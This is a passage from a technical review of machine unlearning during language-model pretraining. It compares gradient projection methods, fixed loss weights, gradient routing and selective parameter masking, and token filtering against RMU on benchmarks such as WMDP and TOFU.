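| NGDiff | (0.20, 0.60) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
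| Projecting g_f only | (1.00, 0.60) | 1.00 | -0.44 | 1.00 |
| PCGrad | (0.36, 1.08) | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| MGDA | (0.10, 0.30) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| CAGrad (c = 0.5) | (0.15, 0.45) | 0.15 | 0.15 | -1.20 |

With gradients of equal length, every method except one-sided projection moves the model in the same direction as the plain sum. PCGrad's vector is 1.8 times as long as that sum, so a higher learning rate would have the same effect. The methods differ mainly when one gradient is much longer than the other. A fixed weight of 0.1 would also correct the -7.00 in the last column.

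GradNorm and MGDA would behave strangely with MaxEnt in pretraining, because MaxEnt starts near its minimum. Its loss can hardly fall, so GradNorm would keep raising its weight, as it does for any task whose loss falls slowly. MGDA's update is the shortest weighted average of the task gradients, which would be almost zero because MaxEnt's gradient is, so training might not start at all. Implementations of MGDA often rescale the gradients first, which would avoid the stall but could turn a tiny, noisy gradient into a large one.

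### Protecting only the retain loss

PCGrad gives the two losses equal priority. In the example, it gives up 64% of the retain progress, partly to protect the forgetting objective. In *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that retention is the primary task in unlearning and forgetting is an auxiliary one, which should proceed only where it does not harm retention. This priority suits pretraining even better, because a developer who loses a few percent of general ability has wasted a lot of compute, whereas one whose active forgetting turns out to be weak can fall back on filtering.

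*GRU* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives one-sided projection from this priority. It finds the vector closest to the original forget gradient, subject to a non-negative inner product with the retain gradient. The solution is the projection rule above, applied only to g_f.

One-sided projection still amounts to weighting the two gradients. In the example, the update (1, 0.6) equals 1.8 g_r + g_f, so projecting the forget gradient has the same effect as raising the retain weight from 1 to 1.8 for that step. This weight changes from step to step as the conflict between the gradients changes.

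The table also shows that the forgetting objective gets worse, with forgetting progress of -0.44. A step on retain text alone would have made it worse by 0.8, and the projected forget gradient recovers only 0.36 of that. Under gradient ascent, the model would keep getting better at forget text, at 55% of the speed it would under filtering, because much of what it learns from other text also applies to forget text. Multiplying the projected gradient by 2.2 would hold the forgetting objective steady without reducing first-order retain progress. But the squared length of the whole step would then be 2.8 times that of the retain gradient alone, which makes damage from curvature more likely.

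This matters less in a finished model, where GRU can apply the projected forget gradient without adding a retain gradient. In pretraining, the retain gradient cannot be left out because the model learns from it.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Projection guarantees only that a very small step won't raise the retain loss on the batch used to compute g_r. A larger step can raise it through curvature, as the earlier second-order calculation showed.

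Projection removes less of the conflict when the batch's retain gradient is noisy. Suppose noise makes up 90% of that gradient's squared length and is perpendicular to both the true retain gradient and the forget gradient. If the true retain gradient has length 1, the batch gradient has a squared length of 10. Making the example's forget gradient perpendicular to the batch gradient then changes its inner product with the true retain gradient only from -0.8 to -0.72. Nine tenths of the conflict with the true gradient remains, even though the conflict measured on the batch is now zero.

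To reduce the noise, Wang and colleagues replace the batch's retain gradient with a moving average over recent steps, and they cap the length of the projected gradient. The average introduces some error because the older gradients were computed with older parameters. Their batches had 32 examples, so the far larger batches used in pretraining should reduce the noise. However, parameters change quickly early in a pretraining run, which should increase the error in the average.

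Adam can also reintroduce the conflict after projection. Yu and colleagues pass the corrected gradient to Adam, which rescales each parameter's step separately. If the retain gradient is (1, 1) and the projected forget gradient is (1, -1), their inner product is zero. If Adam then halves the first parameter's step, the forget part becomes (0.5, -1) and the inner product falls to -0.5. The final update can therefore harm the retain loss even though the projection was exact.

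### Results in finished language models

Wang and colleagues added GRU to five unlearning methods on TOFU and found that it improved both forgetting and general performance for all five. When Llama-2-7B had to forget 5% of the fictitious authors, adding GRU to plain gradient ascent raised the logarithm of the forget quality from -16.93 to -3.52. This is a large gain, but forget quality was still below the usual threshold of 0.05. The runs were short, with five passes over the forget data on TOFU and 20 steps on WMDP.

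Xiao and colleagues tested one-sided projection and a second method, SAGO, on WMDP. For each parameter, SAGO uses the forget gradient if the forget and retain gradients have the same sign, and the retain gradient if they have opposite signs. They used Zephyr-7B as the model and Wikipedia text as the retain set, and measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. Guessing scores about 25% on both WMDP and MMLU.

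| Objective | Combination | Accuracy on hazardous biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | | 64.4% | 59.8% |
| GradDiff | Plain sum | 24.7% | 25.1% |
| GradDiff | One-sided projection | 24.5% | 53.0% |
| GradDiff | SAGO | 26.0% | 54.1% |
| SimNPO with a retain term | Plain sum | 26.1% | 26.7% |
| SimNPO with a retain term | One-sided projection | 28.7% | 56.4% |
| SimNPO with a retain term | SAGO | 28.2% | 57.4% |

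Projection recovered most of the model's general ability with little or no reduction in forgetting, but it did less well on knowledge closely related to what was forgotten. In another test, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had to forget 50 famous people and was then scored on topics closely related to them. The original model scored 85.1. GradDiff reduced this to 15.5 on its own, 18.8 with projection, and 32.1 with SAGO. The best combination, SimNPO with SAGO, scored 56.9.

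The gradients also stayed in conflict. Over 100 steps on WMDP's cybersecurity task, the average cosine similarity between the two gradients was -0.40 under GradDiff and -0.52 with projection, even though the model trained with projection kept more of its general ability. Projection limited the effect of the conflict on each step but did not make the two losses more compatible.

### Methods that change the gradients themselves

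Patel and Qiu use the look-ahead step described earlier to steer training towards parameters where the two gradients agree. They measured the gap between the unlearned image classifier and one retrained without the forget data, averaged over four scores. When the classifier had to forget 10% of the CIFAR-10 images, the gap was 0.89 percentage points, compared with 1.62 for the best earlier method. When it had to forget half the images, the gap was 2.62, slightly worse than an earlier method's 2.18.

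Agreement between gradients did not prevent a large drop in accuracy on retained images in the harder CIFAR-100 task, where half the images were to be forgotten. Accuracy on the remaining training images fell to 87.2%, whereas the retrained classifier scored 99.99%.

In *UNO*, Mandal and Gottwald (2025) train only on retain data and add a penalty proportional to the squared cosine between the ordinary gradients on retain and forget data. The penalty favours parameters where learning from one kind of data has no effect on the other. They tested the method on image generators with between 0.6 million and 675 million parameters. On handwritten digits, UNO removed the digit 1 about 20 times faster than a form of gradient projection, although each step took about three times as long.

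Relearning tests gave mixed results. The digit model relearned the digit 1 more slowly than a model trained only on retain data. But a face generator that had unlearned male faces relearned them faster than one trained only on retain data, so it still contained information about them.

UNO would be an unusual option for pretraining, because without its penalty on agreement between the two gradients, it is ordinary training on filtered data. The penalty could make the model less likely to learn forbidden-domain skills from related text, but it applies equally to helpful and harmful agreement. Early in pretraining, it would probably slow the learning of grammar and common words, which forbidden and permitted text both teach.

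### Updating only some parameters

*Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (Sondej, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter rule than projection. Its disruption masking applies the forget gradient to a parameter only if that gradient has the same sign as a running average of the retain gradient. If the retain gradients are (2, 1, -1, 1) and the forget gradients are (-1, 2, -3, -1), the forget update becomes (0, 2, -3, 0). A separate update then applies the retain gradient without the mask.

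The mask is also safer with Adam. Every remaining forget entry has the same sign as the retain gradient, and Adam's rescaling can't change that because it multiplies each entry by a positive amount. Momentum and noise can still make the signs differ. If noise makes up 90% of a parameter's average squared retain gradient, the sign from a single batch is right only about 63% of the time, so the running average is important.

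MUDMAN combines the mask with two other techniques. It computes the forget gradient on a copy of the model that has been relearning the forget set, so that training can target abilities the main model still has but no longer shows. It also scales the forget gradient to a constant norm, because the gradient otherwise shrinks late in unlearning.

Unlike most work on gradient conflict, MUDMAN's experiments measured success mainly by resistance to relearning. Sondej and colleagues used models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters and ran hundreds of trials per method, each with a fixed amount of relearning. In the main comparison, they rejected any trial that raised the retain loss by more than 0.05. MUDMAN did 40% better than an adapted version of TAR, an earlier method that also trains against a relearning copy, and most of the improvement came from the mask.

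The team's progress report, *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]*, explains why ordinary unlearning does so much damage. When a model unlearns that the capital of France is Paris, it also unlearns that the capital of Italy is Rome, about 75% as strongly. One way to make "Paris" less likely is to damage the model's understanding of the word "capital". The team also tried projection, which helped, but less than masking.

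One commenter on the report made a fair objection that the retain loss in an illustrative run without masking rose so much that the model would have been useless, and that better settings should have prevented this. An author agreed that a lower forgetting rate would help but said training would then take much longer. On that reading, masking mainly saves compute for a given amount of damage.

The same author described early results from a successor method, which removes irrelevant parts of the model's internal activations before computing the forget gradient. Without training on retain data, the method cut WMDP accuracy from 40% to 28% and raised loss on general web text only slightly. The drop in accuracy also persisted after fine-tuning on facts that revealed little about the forgotten ones.

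Sondej and colleagues use selective updates to avoid changing weights unnecessarily, because pretraining has already made the weights nearly optimal. That assumption fails during pretraining itself. Random weights have nothing worth preserving, and the sign of a parameter's retain gradient may change many times before the parameter becomes useful.

SAGO discards the retain gradient wherever its sign matches the forget gradient's. If the retain gradient is (1, 1) and the forget gradient is (-0.1, 0.1), SAGO's update is (1, 0.1). Its cosine with the retain gradient is 0.77, compared with 0.995 for projection, so Xiao and colleagues' claim that SAGO always follows the retain gradient more closely than projection does is wrong when the forget gradient is small. This is plausible in pretraining, where the retain gradient is large. Keeping the full retain gradient, as MUDMAN does, would avoid this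 problem.

### The case for fixed weights

Two large comparisons in 2022 cast doubt on specialised methods for multi-task learning. In one of them, *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) used image tasks and simulated robot tasks to compare such methods, including PCGrad and MGDA, with a plain sum of the losses. None of these methods consistently beat the plain sum once the researchers added standard techniques against overfitting and instability.

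Kurin and colleagues proved that PCGrad amounts to changing the weights of the losses during training, and that with two tasks it stops wherever the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, even if the combined loss is not at a minimum there. They suggest that PCGrad and similar methods sometimes help because this incomplete optimisation reduces overfitting. A language model that sees most of its training text only once has little overfitting to reduce, so incomplete optimisation would probably just make it less capable.

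Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, ran the comparison closest to pretraining. They trained transformers from scratch to translate English into two languages, keeping the models small, at 120 million parameters, to make the tasks compete harder. For the French and Chinese pair, each model trained for about 530,000 steps. They then looked for the best tradeoffs that fixed task weights could achieve, using nine mixtures of the two languages and six learning rates.

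MGDA, GradNorm and PCGrad all gave results on the same tradeoff curve as the fixed weights. Their adaptive weights barely changed in most runs. When the second language was Romanian, which had little training data, a fixed mixture did better than all three methods on both languages.

Xin and colleagues also found that searching only three widely spaced learning rates caused six to seven times as much variation in results as changing the random seed. A method with no real benefit can therefore seem better than the baseline just because its inventors tuned it more carefully. Computing separate gradients for each task slowed training from about 12 steps a second to about 5. Spending the same time on a larger model with fixed task weights improved performance on both languages.

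These results would be expected if every loss were convex. Each best possible tradeoff would then be the optimum for some set of fixed loss weights, so no other method could beat training to convergence with well-chosen weights. Neural network losses aren't convex, but the translation results suggest that this makes little difference in practice.

### Do the language model results answer the sceptics?

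The gains on WMDP are far too large to be noise from tuning, but the comparison is weak because the baseline, GradDiff with a plain sum of the two losses, scored no better than guessing on MMLU. Xiao and colleagues gave both losses a default weight of 1 and varied the weights between 0.1 and 1 when they needed to match the baseline's forgetting. They don't report the tradeoff across a full range of fixed weights, and a smaller weight on forgetting might have given a much better baseline.

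Rebalancing the losses could account for about nine tenths of the MMLU improvement in the SAGO paper, though the weight had to change during the run. The paper instead concludes that reshaping the gradients is the key to better tradeoffs. Projecting the forget gradient for the whole network at once, which is equivalent to changing one loss weight at each step, raised MMLU from 25.1% to 51.0%. Projecting it separately for each module raised MMLU to 53.0%, and SAGO reached 54.1%.

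Bu and colleagues come closer to the test the sceptics asked for. They compared NGDiff with a range of fixed weights on TOFU, using the 1.3-billion-parameter model Phi-1.5, and found that NGDiff did better. On Llama-2-7B, they report that it achieved 40% higher general performance than other methods at a similar level of forgetting. But NGDiff also adjusts its learning rate. Every ten steps, it measures the retain loss at three points along the update, fits a parabola and moves to the minimum. Some of the gain may come from these adjustments rather than from the normalised gradients.

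Unlearning may also be an exception to the sceptics' findings. The gradient ascent objective has no minimum, so a fixed weight that works at step 10 may wreck the model by step 50. The theory supporting fixed weights assumes that training converges, but unlearning runs usually stop long before that. A method that limits the damage from each step can therefore be useful even if it doesn't improve the final tradeoff.

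Pretraining with a bounded forgetting loss looks more like the translation experiments, because the run is long, both losses have a minimum, and training starts from a random initialization. Xin and colleagues left open whether their findings extend to self-supervised learning, which includes next-token prediction. They also trained 54 models to trace each tradeoff curve, which would be too expensive for a large language model. Adaptive methods might therefore still find a reasonable loss weight with fewer training runs, even if they can't improve on the best one.

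### When the two losses disagree about the same context

Suppose a context occurs equally often in forget and retain text and has only two possible next tokens. The first token follows it 70% of the time in retain text, but MaxEnt's target probability for that token is 50%. If one logit controls the prediction, the retain and MaxEnt gradients have opposite signs whenever the predicted probability is between 50% and 70%, so their cosine is -1.

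With equal fixed weights, the model converges to a prediction of 60%, which raises its loss on retain text by 0.022 nats. One-sided projection cancels the whole forget gradient whenever it opposes the retain gradient, so the model converges to about 70%, as it would with loss masking, and forgets nothing in that context.

PCGrad does worse than fixed weights. The model starts at 50%, where MaxEnt's gradient is zero, and the first step moves it slightly towards 70%. The two gradients then point in exactly opposite directions, so PCGrad cancels both and learning stops. If the model stays near 50%, its loss on retain text is about 0.082 nats above the minimum, nearly four times the excess with fixed weights.

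A real network has many contexts and noisy batches, so its gradients would almost never be exactly opposed. Yu and colleagues make this point about PCGrad and saw no such stalling in their experiments. But the example shows that in a shared context, gradient correction can move the prediction to the minimum of either loss or to somewhere in between, and a suitable fixed weight could have reached any of these outcomes.

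### What carries over to pretraining

No published test of the unlearning methods above starts from random initialisation. Their runs began with a model that already predicted retain text well, and most lasted between 20 and a few hundred steps, so small errors from curvature, noise and Adam had little time to add up.

Wang and colleagues warn that GRU depends on a representative retain set, while unlearning benchmarks often use a narrow one, such as questions about other fictitious authors. This weakness of projection would largely disappear in pretraining, where the retain set is the rest of the corpus and so covers almost everything the developer wants the model to learn. Rare subjects would still appear in too few batches for the projection to protect them reliably.

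Normalising the gradients looks unsuitable for unlikelihood and MaxEnt. NGDiff and MUDMAN would scale their shrinking gradients back up to a fixed length, including at the start of training, when those gradients would be mostly noise.

The most promising setup is probably a bounded forgetting loss with a small fixed weight, plus one-sided projection if it proves worth the extra computation. A sweep on small models could be used to choose the weight, though with the same risk of trouble late in training as in the protein experiment. To justify projection, a researcher would have to compare it with several fixed weights at the same total compute, then run a relearning test on the models from both methods. If projection keeps the retain loss low only by cancelling most of the forgetting, the model trained with it should have little advantage over loss masking on that test.

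## Does giving the unwanted domain its own parameters avoid the conflict?

Gradient correction tries to reconcile two losses that act on the same parameters. Another approach is to let the model learn the unwanted domain, but only in a small set of designated parameters that the developer deletes after training. The model trains on forget text with the ordinary next-token loss, so it is never rewarded for predicting badly and no loss can fall without limit.

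### Expand, route, ablate

The general method comes from Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*. Gradient routing leaves the forward pass unchanged and multiplies the gradients by a mask in the backward pass. The mask depends on the text, so a developer can choose which parameters each document or token updates. Removing a domain takes three steps:

1. **Expand:** add randomly initialised neurons to some of the model's layers.
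2. **Route:** train from scratch on all the text, but on chosen forget tokens, reduce the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers.
3. **Ablate:** delete the added neurons, then fine-tune very briefly on retain text to repair the damage.

Some versions of the method still maximise a loss, because the reduced learning rate can be negative, which amounts to gradient ascent in part of the network.

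Cloud and colleagues tested gradient routing on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The forget set was every story that mentioned a tree, forest or woodland, about 20% of the data. When some of these stories were unlabelled, gradient routing removed more of the ability than data filtering did, even after fine-tuning on 64 forget stories, but the loss on other stories rose in proportion to the amount of text routed. When every forget story was labelled, filtering resisted fine-tuning best. Gradient routing did no better than RMU, the post-training method, once the researchers corrected for its general damage.

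A larger test shows how much the rest of a model can depend on the designated neurons. In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus" and "RNA", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 nats on virology text, but by 1.94 on general web text. After 32 steps of fine-tuning on web text and some retraining on two virology documents, most of the general damage was gone. The loss was then 0.03 nats above its original level on web text and 0.18 above it on virology text.

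### Masking parameters instead of activations

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduces selective gradient masking (SGTM), a version of gradient routing designed to disturb training less. SGTM sets aside a few attention heads and neurons in every layer for the unwanted domain, and treats each of three kinds of text differently.

| Text | Forward pass | Backward pass | Parameters that learn |
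|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled forget | Normal | Discard the gradients of all other parameters | Designated only |
| Labelled retain | Set the designated parameters to zero | Normal | All others |
| Unlabelled | Normal | Normal | Both |

On labelled text, the forget and retain gradients have no parameters in common, so their inner product is zero. Adam rescales each parameter's step separately, so the two updates still don't overlap. After gradient projection, the same rescaling can bring the conflict back. Zeroing the designated parameters on labelled retain text also trains the rest of the model to work without them.

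The original gradient routing method masks the gradients of activations, the numbers that pass between layers. This also changes the gradients of parameters in earlier layers. Suppose a designated parameter affects the loss through two later neurons, with a gradient of -0.9 through an ordinary neuron and 0.1 through a designated one. The full gradient is -0.8, so training should raise the parameter. Masking the ordinary neuron's activation gradient leaves only 0.1, so training lowers it. SGTM computes all the gradients normally before discarding any, so the designated parameters still get their full gradients.

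Activation masking also lets forget text update some parameters that the developer will keep. The weights that carry a neuron's output to the next layer get their gradient before backpropagation reaches the mask. SGTM blocks these updates too.

The difference was large in the Wikipedia experiment described below, where the original method finished training with roughly the losses that a filtered model had reached after 20% of its training. However, all the masking methods used the same number of designated heads and neurons, and the original method might have done better with other settings.

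### Removing Spanish from a bilingual model

In their first experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on 1.2 billion tokens of children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget domain. They designated one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 MLP neurons in each layer. (The MLP is the part of a transformer layer that processes each token position separately.)

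They then hid the labels of some Spanish stories. With 1% hidden, SGTM had a higher Spanish loss than filtering at any given English loss, and its final Spanish loss was close to that of a perfect filter. But its final English loss only matched the level the filtered model had reached 80% of the way through training. Both models had trained on all the English stories, so SGTM made learning English noticeably less efficient.

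SGTM worked much better when labels were missing. When 20% of the Spanish text was unlabelled, the model was trained on 144 million Spanish tokens without masking. Its Spanish loss was about the same as that of an ordinary model trained on all the English text and only 965,000 Spanish tokens. Shilov and colleagues call the ratio of the second number to the first leakage, which is 0.7% here and 100% for filtering by definition. Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and was lower in larger models, at least between 8 million and 64 million parameters.

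These figures probably make SGTM look somewhat better than it is. Deleting parameters can give relevant tokens very low probabilities, which a simple adjustment to the output layer would correct. The researchers made this adjustment in their main comparisons but not when they measured leakage. Spanish and English also differ in most of their words, which makes them much easier to separate than, say, virology and medicine.

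They also varied the share of English text wrongly labelled as Spanish. SGTM kept its advantage over filtering in forgetting across most of the range, except when the classifier caught every Spanish story. However, its English loss was usually higher than with filtering. As with filtering, a false label only stops the retained parameters from learning from that story.

### Removing biology from Wikipedia

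The second experiment used a 254-million-parameter model and 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. Biology articles, 3.7% of the tokens, were the forget set. SGTM again reserved one attention head in 32 for biology, but only 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons per layer. The labels came from Wikipedia's own topic classifier, so biology content in articles on other subjects went unlabelled.

Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed the biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The compute penalty in the table is how much less compute an ordinary run would need to reach the same loss. A negative penalty means the model did better than the ordinary one. The last column shows how many biology tokens of fine-tuning it took to match the ordinary model's biology loss.

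| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge | Tokens to relearn biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | -10% | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | -15% | 92 million |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5–6% | 92 million |
| RMU | | | | 13 million |

The paper gives SGTM's penalty on general knowledge as 5% in some places and 6% in others. The gap between SGTM and filtering is larger, because the filtered models trained for the same number of steps and used the steps saved by filtering to train on other subjects. If the penalty is 5%, SGTM had about 14% less effective compute for general knowledge than the weak filter.

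Relearning took 92 million tokens after SGTM, seven times as many as after RMU. That is about two thirds of all the biology text in the corpus, so the deletion did far more than hide the model's knowledge. But SGTM did no better than the strict filter, and its higher general loss may have slowed its relearning. Compared with less fully trained filtered models that had the same general loss, SGTM took about as long as the weak filter. Its biology loss also fell faster at first, which suggests that the deletion had hidden some knowledge without removing it.

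### Absorption

Unlabelled forget text can update every parameter, yet little of what it teaches the model remains after the designated parameters are deleted. Cloud and colleagues explain this by absorption. Training on labelled text first builds features of the domain in the designated parameters. Those features then help the model predict unlabelled text from the same domain, which leaves less error to drive the other parameters to learn the same features.

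This explanation requires the designated parameters to be active on unlabelled text. Cloud and colleagues also tested DEMix, an older design that has a separate module for each domain and activates only one at a time. Unlabelled forget stories went through the retain module, so the forget module could not absorb anything from them. Deleting the forget module removed the ability only when every forget story had a label.

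Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption in the gradients of their bilingual model. When they gave it unlabelled test stories with no masking, Spanish stories mainly updated the designated parameters, relative to the size of those parameters, and English stories mainly updated the others. But Spanish stories produced only slightly smaller updates to the other parameters than English stories did. The very low leakage is hard to explain unless many of those updates taught the model little Spanish. The researchers suggest that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size.

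The best evidence beyond small models comes from Roland and colleagues, who trained 400-million-parameter models on text with half of the labels removed. An ordinary run would have needed only 60% of its compute to match the modular model's loss on the forget domains, but 85% to match the filtered model's. On general text, it would have needed 96% to match the modular model and 99% to match the filtered one. The modular model therefore forgot much more than the filtered model and was only slightly worse on general text.

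### Separation can be too strict

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, found two problems with forced separation. To remove verbatim memories of repeated stories, they trained one set of neurons only on those stories and the rest only on all other stories. The model learned more slowly than an ordinary one. Deleting the neurons trained on repeated stories then made the model worse on new stories, and the damage grew over training.

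The second problem is co-adaptation. The memorisation neurons were active in the forward pass on every story, so the other neurons adapted to them even though the two sets never shared an update. SGTM's zeroing step addresses this. The slow learning was probably worse than it would be for a rare domain, because 100 stories repeated 128 times made up about 39% of the training sequences.

In their alternative, memorisation sinks, all text updates a shared set of neurons, and each sequence also activates its own fixed selection of "sink" neurons. In the shared neurons, training on other text keeps overwriting details specific to one sequence. The sinks are inactive most of the time, so those details last longer there and gradually accumulate. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, removing the sinks closed at least half of the gap between the loss on repeated stories and the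 loss on new ones, without raising the loss on new ones. In smaller tests, the method tolerated errors in about 10% of the labels that link repeated copies.

A later version, in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026), gives each source its own selection of sinks. A billion-parameter model trained this way on about 6 million Wikipedia articles, each treated as a source, averaged 0.560 on four benchmarks, compared with 0.555 for an ordinary model. The average might miss a small loss of ability, because both models scored only slightly above chance on one of the four, the two-choice benchmark Winogrande.

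Switching off an article's sinks removed most facts found only in that article and preserved facts that also appeared elsewhere. A developer responding to a copyright claim wants this result, but it would be a failure for hazardous knowledge, which the model should lose however many sources contain it. Treating a whole domain as one source would help. Ghosal and colleagues did this with the seven Harry Potter books, and the model relearned them no faster than one that had never seen them. But facts about virology, unlike the plot of a novel, also appear in plenty of text on other subjects.

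### Tests up to five billion parameters

Roland and colleagues trained the largest models in these studies, with up to 5 billion parameters. Their method, GRAM, adds a small MLP module to each layer for each of four domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Text from these domains made up about 1% of the training data. Text from a given domain always updated that domain's modules, but updated the shared parameters only some of the time.

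GRAM closely matched data filtering on general text at every size from 50 million parameters upwards. As with filtering, larger models lost more of the removed domains and resisted relearning better, although the relearning test used only about 500,000 tokens per domain. The results for the 2-billion and 5-billion-parameter models come from only one training run each.

At this scale, a problem with how gradients are added up can look like interference. Large training runs often split each batch into pieces and sum their gradients before taking a step. If the pieces come from different domains, each module can receive gradients from text it should ignore. In a 200-million-parameter test, keeping the gradients separate raised GRAM's compute ratio on general text from 0.94 to 0.99, where 1 matches an ordinary run. But an ordinary model also improved from 0.95 to 1.00 when its batches mixed domains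 in the same way, so GRAM itself lowered the ratio by only about 1% in both cases.

### What interference remains

SGTM deletes about 3% of the attention heads and 1.6% of the MLP neurons in the Wikipedia model, a small loss of capacity. The remaining parameters also learn nothing from the labelled biology articles. If those articles were as useful for general knowledge as any others, this would be equivalent to losing 3.7% of the training compute, which is most of the 5–6% penalty.

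Designating more parameters would waste more capacity, but designating too few might weaken absorption. Before deletion, the Wikipedia model was still poor at biology, with a compute penalty of 85%. If the designated parameters can't learn a domain well, the model makes errors on unlabelled forget text, and training can reduce those errors by teaching the domain to the other parameters.

**Training with parameters switched off.** In a small model trained on children's stories, Roland and colleagues varied how often they activated a random module on general text. After they deleted all the modules, the compute ratio on general text was 0.98 if the modules had never been active on it, and 0.79 if one always had been. A developer who intends to delete the modules should therefore keep them off on general text, but absorption only works if they are on when unlabelled forget text appears. As a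 compromise, SGTM's Wikipedia run switched off the designated parameters for only 10% of the non-biology text.

Separate parameters can't help when both domains need the same knowledge. In another experiment on the same stories, the compute ratio on general text was 0.90 when no forget text could update the shared parameters and 0.97 when all of it could. But allowing those updates also made the removal almost useless, because the compute ratio on forget text after fine-tuning rose from 0.78 to 0.97.

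SGTM's 38% penalty on subjects related to biology is probably the clearest case. The weak filter also kept the final model from learning from biology articles, but its penalty was only 7%. Absorption could explain much of the difference, because articles on medicine and chemistry contain biology, and the model may have stored what it learned from them in the parameters that the researchers later deleted. Some of that loss is intended, but it could be a serious problem for a developer who wants a model that is good at medicine and ignorant of dangerous biology.

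Separation may also be useful without any deletion. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, trained six 254-million-parameter models on Wikipedia, varying the share of training steps that used SGTM from none to all. They kept the designated parameters and used ordinary unlearning methods to remove biology. For the same rise in biology loss, the most separated models had about four times less damage on retain text under RMU and a weighted form of GradDiff. Under a third method, the damage was only 1.3 times smaller, and the error ranges overlapped.

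SGTM may also have changed other properties of these models, but this is still the most direct evidence that shared internal structure causes some of the interference. Applying SGTM only during the last 60% of training gave most of the benefit. A developer might therefore be able to train normally at first, separate the domains later, and apply an active penalty only near the end. Wybitul and colleagues applied unlearning only to finished models, so we don't yet know whether this schedule would reduce interference during pretraining.

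## Does active forgetting achieve more than leaving the loss out?

An active forgetting penalty can interfere with language modelling, so it is worth using only if it leaves the model knowing less of the target material than filtering or loss masking does, or makes that knowledge harder to restore.

The main reason to expect a benefit is that filters miss some of the forbidden text. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of it and the model trains normally on the other 5%. Under loss masking, the model slowly learns the subject from the text the classifier missed. If gradient ascent with weight w is applied to the labelled text, and the missed text resembles it, the net weight on the subject is 0.05 - 0.95w. A w of about 0.053 would then cancel the learning from the missed text. Gradient ascent might also counter what the model picks up from harmless text on neighbouring subjects.

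Active forgetting may cancel the leak from missed documents only in the model's outputs. A model can reach a high loss on medical text by detecting that the text is medical and then predicting it badly, while retaining what it learned from those documents. A little fine-tuning might then restore its ability to predict medical text. A masked loss doesn't reward this kind of suppression.

### How much zero loss achieves

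Active forgetting has to beat strong results from Rathi and Radford, who trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages, aiming to remove medicine and keep biology. They used a small classifier to score every token, then either masked the loss on medical tokens or used "removal", which also replaces each one with a placeholder so that the model never reads it.

With removal, the largest model was as bad at medical text as an ordinary model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the compute. Filtering whole documents made it only as bad as an ordinary model trained with about 1/30 of the compute. The 1/7,000 figure is probably rough, because it seems to require extending the ordinary models' curve to less compute than any of them used. Compute in this series grows with the square of model size, so the smallest model used about 1/900 as much as the largest.

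After instruction tuning, the filtered models also scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. When asked how adults usually get botulism, the model trained with loss masking gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology, the subject closest to medicine, but had no visible effect on other sciences or the humanities.

Filtering depended heavily on good labels. When Rathi and Radford flipped some labels at random, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A stricter threshold compensated for a poor classifier if the model was large enough, though it made the model somewhat worse at everything. Starting the masking 40% of the way through training also made it about ten times less effective. A penalty could help most under these conditions, because masking can't reverse what the model has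 already learned.

In the same experiments, a simple linear classifier could tell medical tokens from other tokens using the filtered models' internal representations almost as well as it could using an ordinary model's, and the gap closed with scale. Representations can therefore distinguish a subject about which the model has learned very little, so the same result for a penalised model would not show that it retains hidden medical knowledge. Telling neurology from infectious disease is a more informative test. The filtered models' representations were much less useful for this, and applying the test to a penalised model might reveal knowledge that does not appear in its outputs.

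### RMU as the method to beat

Studies of filtering often use RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, to represent unlearning after training. It acts on a finished model's internal activations instead of its predictions. In its usual form, RMU minimises

|h(x_f) - c u|² + α |h(x_r) - h₀(x_r)|²

Here h is the activations at a middle layer, and h₀ is the original model's activations at the same layer. The forget text is x_f, the retain text is x_r, u is a fixed random direction, and c and α are constants. The first term pushes activations on forget text towards a meaningless vector, which leaves later layers with little usable information. The second keeps activations on retain text close to the original model's. Researchers typically update only the MLP weights in that layer and the two before it, so much of the model's original knowledge probably remains in the other weights.

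Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their 1.8-billion-parameter models on PubMed articles until each matched the ordinary model's loss. The RMU model started with a medical loss of 10.73 nats, about three times that of the model trained with token removal, but its loss dropped steeply within a couple of steps. Compared with undoing RMU, undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens, undoing loss masking took 3 times as many, and undoing token removal took 13 times as many.

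The effect of removal therefore lasted more than four times as long as that of masking, although both give medical tokens zero loss. The difference must arise because masking leaves the medical tokens in the model's context. A penalty that leaves forbidden tokens in the text has the same disadvantage, so it should have to outperform removal as well as masking.

Outperforming RMU is also becoming less significant, because RMU has been improved. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) combines it with a technique that targets minor components of a model's representations. Under fine-tuning, a model treated with both recovers less of its hazardous knowledge than one treated with RMU alone.

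### What filtering fails to prevent

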